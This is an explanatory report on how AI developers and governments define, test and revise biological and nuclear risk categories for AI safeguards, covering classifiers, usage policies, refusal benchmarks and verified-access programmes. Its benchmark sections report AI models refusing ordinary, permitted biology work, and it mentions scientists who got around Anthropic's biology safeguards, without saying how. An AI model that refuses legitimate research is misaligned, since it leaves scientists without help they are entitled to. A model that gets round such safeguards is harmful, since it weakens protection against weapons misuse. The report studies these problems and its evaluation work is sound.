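Anthropic's nuclear classifier was based almost directly on an official list. Starting in April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, tested Claude models for about a year in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.

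The list describes signs of a worrying conversation rather than naming items, as a control list does. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The NNSA confirmed which prompts were harmful, and the company adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. Artificial prompts suited both sides because the agency could not reveal classified information and the company did not want to hand over users' conversations.

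Anthropic reports that, in a preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so the test checked for false alarms on a fairly small number of harmless ones. Harmless prompts presumably make up a far larger share of real use.

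The classifier raised false alarms once it was running on a share of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The false alarms arose because the mix of conversations had changed in a way the artificial prompts had not prepared the classifier for, not because the list had become less accurate.

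Anthropic planned to share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Adapting the approach to biology would be harder. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* noted in 2024 that AI tools for designing biological molecules were advancing much faster than any equivalent for nuclear weapons. A list of nuclear indicators can probably stay useful for years, but biologists would have to revise theirs more often. Biology also has many more legitimate users, whose questions are closer to the dangerous ones.

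### What a match triggers

When the biology classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At the launch on 9 June 2026, restricted requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the safeguards for all subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5.

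Falling back to a second model is less disruptive for the user than a refusal. A nurse with an ordinary question still gets a competent answer, which makes it easier for Anthropic to define the restricted category broadly. But the protection depends on the second model being too weak to give serious help. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, it changed the help users could get from a restricted request without changing the category.

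The usage policy states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". The classifier's category is deliberately wider than the policy's, since Anthropic blocks virology on Fable 5 but does not forbid studying it. Professionals can apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Until November 2026, its policy provided for action when the company learned of a violation (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The new version lowers the standard to suspicion but adds warnings as a milder response. It also lets the company agree on different restrictions with some government customers.

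Reaching a threshold in a safety framework has consequences for the company. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that the company expected its coming models to reach the High threshold for biology, and described the protections it was preparing. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a model had Critical hacking capabilities. The framework lets the company treat a model as dangerous before it has proof, just as a catch-all export control requires someone to act on incomplete evidence.

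### The record of revisions

The table lists the main public changes in 2025 and 2026 that affected these categories or how the companies apply them.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework and stops tracking nuclear and radiological risks alongside biological and chemical ones | Lessons from testing and outside experts, and clearer criteria for which risks to prioritise |
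| 15 September 2025 | Anthropic's usage policy specifically bans developing CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives | None for this clause |
| October 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its usage policies | One set of rules for all its products |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked | To release the model both safely and quickly |
| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic announces new rules for the biology classifier | To reduce false positives |
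| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic's usage policy covers more ways of modifying an agent | Mostly clarification, along with new capabilities and new patterns of misuse |

OpenAI states its reasons in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company moved nuclear and radiological risks to a group of subjects for further research instead of dropping them altogether.

Anthropic's weapons clause became more specific with each revision. Before September 2025, it banned making or modifying weapons and "dangerous materials" in general terms. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that year's changes on hacking, politics and law enforcement but did not mention the new weapons wording. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, a journalist's comparison of the two versions, reported that change. The new clause also covered modifications meant to evade detection or medical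 treatment, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). The November 2026 version added lethality, transmissibility, virulence and environmental persistence.

The case of the scientists who got around Anthropic's biological safeguards may have prompted that last addition. On 10 September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported the company's view that the scientists' use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. The new policy came out four weeks later and took effect five weeks after that. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the revision draws on patterns of misuse from the past year, including in weapons development, but it doesn't connect any particular case to the clause on modifying agents.

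The rule took effect 63 days after the case was published, far faster than any revision of the select agent list. But earlier misuse had to wait for Anthropic's next revision. Anthropic describes the updates as yearly, and according to Rijo's list of effective dates, the previous version had been in force for almost 14 months and the one before it for nearly 15.

The companies also explain much less than government agencies do. CDC published its replies to the main arguments about *Brucella*, so readers can judge its reasoning. Anthropic's account of the August classifier change is unusually full for a company, though it omits the new rules. Publishing them in detail might help people get around them, but withholding them means that outside biologists can check the rules for gaps only by trying questions one at a time.

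### The Johns Hopkins criticism of a US definition

Governments have begun to write their own definitions. In April 2024, NIST published a draft guide to the risks of generative AI. One of its categories, "CBRN Information", covered easier access to harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". The guide was voluntary, but companies often use NIST's categories in their own risk assessments.

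The Johns Hopkins center, which studies biosecurity, replied in June that the definition was both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because it would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature, even though those facts add little to anyone's ability to cause harm. "Dangerous biological materials" could even include a laboratory chemical that causes severe allergic reactions. The definition was too narrow because it covered only information. It did not fit well with an AI system that ran laboratory robots to make a pathogen, which might give its user no information, or with an AI tutor that patiently taught laboratory beginners.

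The center suggested a category of "CBRN Capabilities", defined by whether a system could enable society-wide harm. It also wanted NIST to separate the four kinds of weapon, because the measures that reduce each risk differ. It asked NIST to prioritize two dangers: bringing back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and creating new pathogens that could start pandemics.

NIST addressed part of this in its final text of July 2024. It renamed the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and added design capabilities to the definition. The category now covers tools for designing molecules, though laboratory robots still fit awkwardly. NIST kept the four kinds of weapon together and did little about the complaint that the category was too broad. The final phrase, "other dangerous materials or agents", is if anything broader than the draft's.

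The center's own wording would have excluded the allergy example, because a reaction in one person does not harm society. That wording would have been harder to apply to the anthrax question, because someone would still have to decide how much a given fact contributes to an attack.

### What the EU and California require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks in their most advanced models: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Like the companies' texts, the code names no agents, and it describes the CBRN risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the damage they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

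Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. OpenAI's May 2026 framework uses the code's four headings, and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the same subjects. Both companies seem to have organised these documents around the European definition while keeping older frameworks with different categories. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least yearly, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law against developers of these models since August 2026.

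California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One way a model can contribute to such a risk is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, which addresses the kind of over-breadth that the Johns Hopkins center found in NIST's draft. But the exclusion is difficult to apply to a model that could be dangerous mainly because it selects and explains public material.

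The largest developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would prevent quiet changes to the framework, but it doesn't cover usage policies, like the one where Anthropic quietly changed its weapons clause in 2025. Neither California nor the EU specifies which biology questions a chatbot should refuse, so a company can change a classifier's boundary without changing anything it has to justify.

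Federal rules add little at this level of detail. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties in the DNA-screening policy of November 2026 do not necessarily extend to the developers of AI models. The government can still order a whole model out of use without defining a category. According to Anthropic, it issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

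## Do AI safeguards recognise dangers that no list names?

AI safeguards might sometimes recognise dangers that no list names, but there seems to be no published test of this on current models. The closest evidence comes from a small 2025 study of two older models and from 2026 tests in which experts hid a hazard inside an ordinary-looking task. In the larger of those tests, safeguards reacted mostly to the wording of a request, and models given room to reason caught only a few more hazards. Several of the most cautious models also refused many legitimate biology requests.

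### Words, categories and consequences

An AI system can block a dangerous request because it contains a certain word, because it fits a category, or because the system has worked out what an answer could lead to. At the school with the nut ban, the hurried helper confiscates doughnuts because the word contains "nut". A more careful helper reads the ingredients and applies the category "no food that contains nuts". Neither would stop a biscuit made with flour from lupin, which isn't a nut but can set off a reaction in some people who are allergic to peanuts. Only a helper who knew this, and who thought about the pupils as well as the rule, would take the biscuit away.

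Matching words or categories works only if somebody has already described the danger. A very broad category can cover something new, as in the 2026 US research policy, but a person or a model then has to reason about consequences to see that it fits. It is hard to tell from a model's refusal whether the model reasoned this way or matched a familiar word or category. A model may refuse a question about an unfamiliar danger only because the question mentions a virus.

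*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) reports that refusals by small language models often follow whether something is legal rather than how hazardous it is. A safeguard that works this way would lag behind new dangers, just as the official lists do.

### Can a model work out a new danger?

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tested whether two models could recognise a biological danger before it became public. Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-founded the biosecurity group SecureBio, had helped write a report on the danger, and neither model had seen that report in training.

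Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen in a given scenario. Ten used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two used web search alone. On a 100-point scale based on the report, those with Claude averaged 28.5 and those without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on a related idea scored 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with only two people in one group.

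Sonnet did much better when Esvelt questioned it while trying not to give away the answers. Its summary scored about 80, while that of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored 5 under the same conditions. Esvelt suggests that models pass through stages. At first they can't reason about a new danger even with guidance from an expert who knows about it. Then they can, but only with that guidance. Later models might reveal the danger to an expert who didn't know about it, and eventually to anyone.

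This case study covered a single danger. Esvelt's questions may have contained hints, and Sonnet helped grade the answers, including its own. Both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer ones. An exact repeat is no longer possible, because the report is now public and newer models have probably been trained on it.

The study also tested knowledge rather than safeguards, but a model can hardly refuse to help with a danger it doesn't recognise. Sonnet misled many participants by telling them that the danger would not materialise, so a safeguard that relied on its judgement would probably have let related requests through. But a model that can work out an unlisted danger could also explain it to somebody who wants a weapon. Esvelt therefore proposes that developers invite biologists who have kept their concerns private to test new models in secure settings,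 so that safeguards are ready before the ability spreads.

A 2026 forum proposal would test AI safeguards with requests about mirror life, mirror-image organisms that scientists fear could evade immune defences. Mirror life suits the test because experts have warned about it but governments have not officially classed it as a weapon. The proposal predicts that some models will react to vocabulary, others will place the subject in a familiar category such as biological weapons, and more capable ones may infer the harm from the request itself.

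These are only predictions. The author promised results from several models, but none seem to have been published. The plan is to ask models to describe their own safety reasoning. This may not reveal much, because a model's description can differ from its behaviour and can't account for a separate classifier that blocks a request before the model sees it. Mirror life is also becoming a weaker test of how safeguards handle unfamiliar dangers as more is written about it.

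Developers' assessments of newer models don't show whether safeguards would notice a request involving an unfamiliar danger. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not reach its threshold for helping experts pursue novel biological weapons, but that judgement is about how much help the model could give.

### Hidden hazards

Hidden hazards are easier to study than unknown ones. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 46 fictional research tasks, each with a hazard that became clear only after some analysis. They also adapted 61 routine tasks from published research for comparison, then tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in 16 combinations of model and software.

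Depending on the combination, the systems refused between 1 and 62 per cent of the tasks with hidden hazards and between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that the same thing triggered both kinds of refusal. Wintermute and colleagues think it was the surface wording, because the routine tasks contained more terms that a filter might associate with danger.

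Most refusals came from the company's filter, before the model began to reason. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. When the team asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hidden hazards, compared with 13 per cent when they were told to do the work.

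The gain is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few genuine judgements were left to count. Finding a problem when asked to look for one is also easier than noticing it in the middle of a job. The result gives some support to the idea that reasoning can catch dangers that a check on wording would miss, but a company could not yet rely on it.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a smaller test, in which several Anthropic and OpenAI models refused every attempt at a task whose harmful purpose the testers had concealed. But that purpose was a familiar biosecurity concern, so the models may have matched it to a category they already had.

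### BioTIER and a shared blind spot

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how often a model refuses hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 requests:

- 249 concern the gravest risks, which SecureBio thinks models should refuse to help any general user with.
- 149 concern dual-use research that should be open to verified scientists but not to everyone.
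- 144 concern harmless biology, including harmless questions that are close to risky subjects.

Some of the requests name no agent at all, so a model can't do well just by spotting names.

Marshall and colleagues sent each request ten times to 52 models from ten developers, mostly between April and July 2026. The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the hazardous requests, and most answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of hazardous requests but also answered the smallest share of harmless ones, at 76.3 per cent. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary between safe and risky subjects, and it rarely refused plainly harmless biology.

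No open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, refused even half of the hazardous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that these models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. It argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are freely available.

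A single theme, which the authors keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the hazardous requests that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme, which is unlikely to be a coincidence across so many developers. Their categories probably leave out the same thing, although the paper doesn't establish the cause. If so, the gap resembles those in the official lists, and adopting one company's categories across the industry would not have closed it.

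Only 10 of the 398 hazardous requests were refused fairly consistently by every model. Nine were among the most serious risks, and the tenth concerned a select agent. One request is weak evidence, but a listed name may help even a poorly protected model recognise a danger.

BioTIER can't show whether safeguards recognise dangers nobody has thought of, because it tests only risks that its developers thought of. BioTIER says its categories will need periodic review. The benchmark records only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was accurate or would have helped anyone. It uses single requests in English, so it doesn't measure how well a safeguard works in a long conversation.

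The same model's scores can change over time. In repeat tests in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous requests had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which covers newer models, found that refusals by Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent between early October and early November, and attributed the change to xAI's filters.

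### How much legitimate biology do models refuse?

A company can block an unnamed danger without recognising it by blocking the whole subject it belongs to, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic had found in its own assessments that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it cited a US intelligence warning that biotechnology could lead to novel threats. As with US controls on fentanyl-related substances, much of the burden falls on legitimate researchers.

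*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured that drawback for protein design. It used 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set differed only in the target protein, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a higher-risk group that included select agents and toxins.

The 19 models refused an average of 20 per cent of requests about ordinary human proteins, but their rates varied widely. Thirteen refused 6 per cent or fewer, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5 per cent.

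Stricter models were not always better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent of the requests about ordinary human proteins, up from about 33 per cent for the two previous versions, but all three versions refused every request in the highest-risk group. Grok 4.20 refused only 3 per cent of the harmless requests and 82 per cent of the highest-risk ones.

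Refusing a request in the highest-risk group isn't necessarily right, because those requests also described legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues sorted the proteins partly by official lists, so their test favours models that follow the lists and can't show whether a model would recognise a danger that isn't on them.

The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates in each of the three large tests.

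| Test | What it covered | Harmless or routine requests refused | Higher-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 52 models | About 0 to 23.7% | 5.6 to 96.4% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 16 combinations of model and software | 7 to 74% | 1 to 62% |
| RefusalBench | 19 models | 0 to 91.5% | 0 to 100% |

The results differ so much partly because the tests define harmless work differently. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 per cent of BioTIER's harmless requests but less than a quarter of RefusalBench's. BioTIER's are mostly short, general questions, while RefusalBench asks for detailed design work. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model answers most biology questions even if a protein engineer finds it almost unusable. BioSecBench-Refusal doesn't treat all its routine tasks as perfectly safe, and uses them to measure how strict a model is.

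In the newest results, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 per cent of BioTIER's harmless requests on 29 October 2026, well below the lowest score in the original study. A week later it answered 56.7 per cent, while still refusing about 99 per cent of hazardous requests. SecureBio links the improvement to Anthropic's continuing work on false positives. The change suggests that the model's dropped refusals had added very little protection, at least against the risks in the benchmark.

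Scientists had complained about the same model in September. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a laboratory method used on patient samples (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best open-weight answers at 85 per cent and Opus 5's at 75 per cent.

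That was one question with one grader, so it is weak evidence of which model is best. The complaint about inconsistency may matter more. Constantinides reports that in a single week an Opus model refused elementary questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A filter that reacts to wording could behave this way. Constantinides and Quick conclude that researchers in affected fields need a second model for tasks that Claude refuses. If many of them turn to open-weight models, Anthropic's safeguards will cover less of the work they were designed to monitor.

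According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the working scientists who got around some of the company's restrictions used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than Fable 5.

### How much open research touches these categories?

How a category is defined greatly affects how much legitimate work it covers. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 biology papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They first searched the titles and abstracts for agent names, techniques and policy terms taken from the 2024 US research policy and the Australia Group's lists. The search found 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent.

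The team then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. A paper was flagged if its average score over three runs was at least 3 on any criterion. The model flagged 232 papers, or 23.2 per cent. If the same share held for all the papers the word search found, about 1 per cent of the preprints would be flagged. A safeguard that used only the word search would therefore affect more than four times as many papers as one that also applied these criteria.

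The figure is much lower under narrower definitions. The criteria for dual-use research alone flagged 11.4 per cent of the 1,000 papers, and those for pandemic pathogens flagged 14.2 per cent. Only 13 papers met the threshold in both of these groups of criteria and in a third that the team devised for this study.

The scores also depended on which model judged the papers. The average was 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with an open-weight OpenAI model. GPT-4.1's three runs didn't agree closely enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and they met the lower standard for exploratory work on only eight. Agreement was weakest on some of the criteria about practical detail, which matter most in deciding whether a text would help someone do harm.

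A flag doesn't mean a paper is dangerous. The screening covered only titles and abstracts, and the team had no large set of human judgements to check the scores against. Many flagged papers probably serve public health, since research on how a virus infects new hosts helps doctors prepare for outbreaks. The word search would also have missed any paper about a danger that used none of its search terms, so the study can't estimate how much research involves unlisted dangers.

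## Can AI categories be revised quickly enough?

A company can rewrite an AI content category in weeks, but someone first has to notice what the old one missed. That step is likely to account for nearly all the delay when rewriting is fast. Some proposed remedies would help people notice gaps sooner, and others would limit the harm an outdated category does in the meantime, but none can change a model that people have already downloaded.

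### A simple model of the delay

Suppose people take r years to notice a new danger, reviews take place every T years, and a change takes d years to take effect. If someone notices the danger the day before a review, the wait is one day. If they notice it the day after, they wait almost the full T years. If dangers come to light at random points in the cycle, the average wait is half the interval, so:

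average revision lag = r + T/2 + d

The table uses invented figures, purely to illustrate how the parts add up.

| Invented case | Noticing (r) | Average wait for a review (T/2) | Taking effect (d) | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every two years, one year to take effect | 3 years | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |
| Monthly reviews, two weeks to take effect | 3 years | 0.04 years | 0.04 years | About 3.1 years |
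| Review every two years, but people notice after one year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |

The first row shows roughly how an official list works, and the second shows how an AI company might work if it tried hard. The company's lag is almost two years shorter, but revising even faster would shorten it by almost nothing, because noticing the danger now makes up 97 per cent of it. In the third row, a government that keeps its slow procedures but notices the danger two years earlier does slightly better than the company.

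Two weeks may be optimistic, since Anthropic took two months to fix Fable 5's biology classifier even though it had known about the over-blocking from the start. But using two months in the second row raises the total to only 3.2 years.

The formula leaves out several things. Officials sometimes act without waiting for a regular review, as CDC did with the coronavirus hybrids. The formula also assumes that the first review after a discovery ends in a decision, but governments knew about the Novichoks for decades without proposing to list them. When scientists foresee a danger before it exists, as they did with mirror bacteria, r is negative and a control could be ready in time. If a developer has released an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, a later revision never takes effect in copies that other people hold.

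The parts can also affect one another. Staff who look for gaps every month will probably find some dangers sooner than staff who look every two years, but monthly meetings won't reduce r if nobody brings new evidence to them.

### Fixed reviews and expiry dates

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that AI is changing too fast for any risk assessment to stay valid for long. They want developers and policymakers to update their risk thresholds regularly. A fixed review date would help, especially if the review had to be finished by then. An expiry date goes further, because the restriction lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it.

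Expiry dates should help most with over-blocking, which can otherwise last until the people it affects campaign against it. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was committed to giving professional biologists access to Fable's full abilities, but set no date. An expiry date would have forced the company to reconsider the restriction.

Some restrictions are still necessary when they expire. A company that misses the expiry date creates a gap in coverage, so cautious staff will tend to renew everything. Congress kept extending the temporary US order on chemicals related to fentanyl for years without finding out which ones were harmless. Expiry dates therefore seem best suited to precautionary restrictions that a company expects to narrow, and poorly suited to the core ban on helping with weapons.

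### Experts and confidential warnings

Regular reviews do little about r, which depends on whether the people who know about a danger tell the company. One way to arrange that is Esvelt's proposal that biologists with undisclosed concerns test new models in secure settings. An agency can also pass on useful knowledge without revealing secrets, as the US government did when it gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators. Pannu and colleagues suggest a private, secure system for AI developers to share their biosecurity tests with one another and with their governments. Some companies have kept the content of these tests private because publishing it might help people do harm.

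Warning AI companies confidentially is probably the most direct way to shorten the delay, but secrecy makes the resulting categories hard to check. Outside scientists can't tell whether a warning was sound, or whether the company drew the category too widely in response. A narrow category can also reveal the concern, because a model that suddenly refuses one obscure topic draws attention to it. A broad category hides the topic better but blocks more legitimate work.

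A warning system also needs people who are willing to share what they know. The governments that kept quiet about the Novichoks might be just as cautious with an AI company. On expert panels, specialists from the same field may overlook the same things, just as most of the models in the BioTIER study shared a blind spot.

### Tests that trigger a revision

AI models tend to improve in jumps, so a review every January may come just before a major release or long after it. Pannu and colleagues propose that developers test a model's dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance what action each result will trigger. They cite an early Anthropic threshold, a 25 per cent improvement on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons compared with using Google alone. A number fixed beforehand is harder to argue with when a company is in a hurry to release a model. But Anthropic had not disclosed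 the questions, so nobody outside the company could judge whether 25 per cent was the right figure.

Anthropic went through a similar process in September 2026 with Mythos 5.1, the version of its model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests measured its knowledge, and an exercise paired biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic found it more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier, so it kept the same safeguards.

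That was a reasonable use of a threshold, but it measured the model's capability and didn't check whether the categories left anything out. A category can have a gap at any level of capability, and testers won't test for a danger they haven't thought of. Tests before release also miss whatever biologists discover between releases. A company could add other triggers, such as a change to an official list, a published advance that makes a dangerous technique easier, or an outside benchmark that exposes a gap.

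### Models that reason from principles

A model that understood why certain help is harmful might handle some new dangers without waiting for a review or a retrained classifier, because it could apply the same reasons to a subject that no rule mentions. The evidence so far is modest. In the tests with hidden hazards, models rejected only slightly more tasks when asked to judge them instead of carrying them out.

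*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a problem that even a model that reasoned much better would face: many requests are harmful or harmless depending on who makes them and why. The paper's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but someone planning an attack might need it too, and both can tell the model that they work on vaccines. The model usually has only what the user has typed, so it cannot reliably tell them apart.

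Reasoning from principles also makes decisions less predictable. The next version of a model may handle the same request differently even if nobody decided to change the policy.

### Tying categories to credentials

Wybitul's answer is to get the missing information from outside the conversation. The proposed system would work in four steps:

1. The company and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
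2. For each category, they decide what proof a user must provide.
3. As the model produces an answer, the system checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does and the user lacks the proof, the system refuses and explains which verification would give access. If the classification is uncertain, the system can keep a fuller record and review the answer before showing it.

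In Wybitul's illustration from pathogen biology, anyone can ask for basic knowledge. Gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. It leaves a record for investigators and may deter some people, but it can't show that someone is trustworthy.

Defining the categories would take considerable work because biosafety rules mostly classify whole organisms, while a chatbot gives out pieces of knowledge. Experts would have to divide the subject into much smaller parts. Wybitul finds the chemical weapons schedules encouraging because they list precursors as well as finished agents. The comparison is limited, since a precursor is a definite chemical, while it is often unclear where one piece of laboratory know-how ends and another begins. Some harmful knowledge may also consist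 entirely of parts that legitimate researchers need.

The case for credentials is strongest where a company already refuses to answer. If it asks for proof only in those cases, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal. Asking for proof where the model now answers freely does burden them. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. But that is an average across all users, and most of the burden would fall on people who study or treat infectious disease. For some of them, it could affect a large part of their work.

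Credentials would make an overly broad category less harmful, since verified researchers could still do their work, much as registered laboratories can still study select agents. They wouldn't make revision faster. They also wouldn't fix a coverage gap, because the system requires proof only when an answer falls into a defined category.

The main objection is that a credential shows a person's training, not their intentions. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026, as CBS News reported, might well have passed a check on their qualifications. A check on where they worked might have stopped those who had got around the regional limits. With verification, the company would also know whom to investigate afterwards.

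That record creates a privacy risk because it links named people to sensitive questions. Wybitul recommends clear privacy rules and audits that reveal as little as possible about individuals. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could also lose access, and Wybitul suggests approving them by hand until something better exists.

### The access programmes of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both run versions of verified access, but neither follows Wybitul's design closely. They mostly vet a whole organisation and then loosen safeguards for a broad field, instead of checking a separate credential for each category.

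| Programme | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Use of OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations, worldwide since September 2026 | A specialised life sciences model |
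| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life sciences professionals | Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also cover the organisation's internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These conditions partly answer the objection about intent, because colleagues may notice a problem that a certificate would not reveal.

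OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* still blocks weapons-related output for verified users, and the company continues to monitor for abuse. OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

When deciding who can use its specialised model, GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI looks for research with a clear public benefit, safeguards against misuse and tight control over who can log in (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could use the model. In May 2026 OpenAI began sponsoring access for vetted outside developers working on pandemic preparedness (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, 2026).

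Anthropic restricted biology first and arranged access later. On 27 August, about eleven weeks after the launch of Fable 5, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. In September, access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to a set of US organisations. By the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations could get that newer model through the verification programmes. So verification can also lag, leaving legitimate researchers waiting for a system that was meant to spare them the effects of a broad category.

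Large institutions will find these programmes easier to join. A pharmaceutical company has lawyers, a security department and a contact at OpenAI, while a two-person laboratory may have none of these. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models. Under the terms of its July grants for rare disease research, however, projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

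### Models that don't work in words

Some AI models take in genetic sequences or protein structures and produce new ones. A category describing which questions a chatbot may answer is of little use for these models, because the user may never ask a question. Scientists can, however, give GPT-Rosalind instructions in ordinary language. A text classifier can still check the request when a chatbot operates a biological model for a user, but there may be no text to check if the user runs the model directly.

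Pannu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers and governments evaluate these models by their capabilities, without tying the tests to particular pathogens. They start from the kinds of experiments that US policy already treats as dual-use and ask whether a model could do them or make them easier. They would first test for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a toxin or a pathogen that doesn't spread does more limited harm.

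A result above a preset threshold would lead to action. The developer might leave worrying data out of training, try to remove knowledge from the finished model or restrict who can use it. A government might also weigh the model's risks and benefits before release. Since none of this requires a list of organisms, a model could fail the evaluation because of an ability that applies to an unlisted pathogen.

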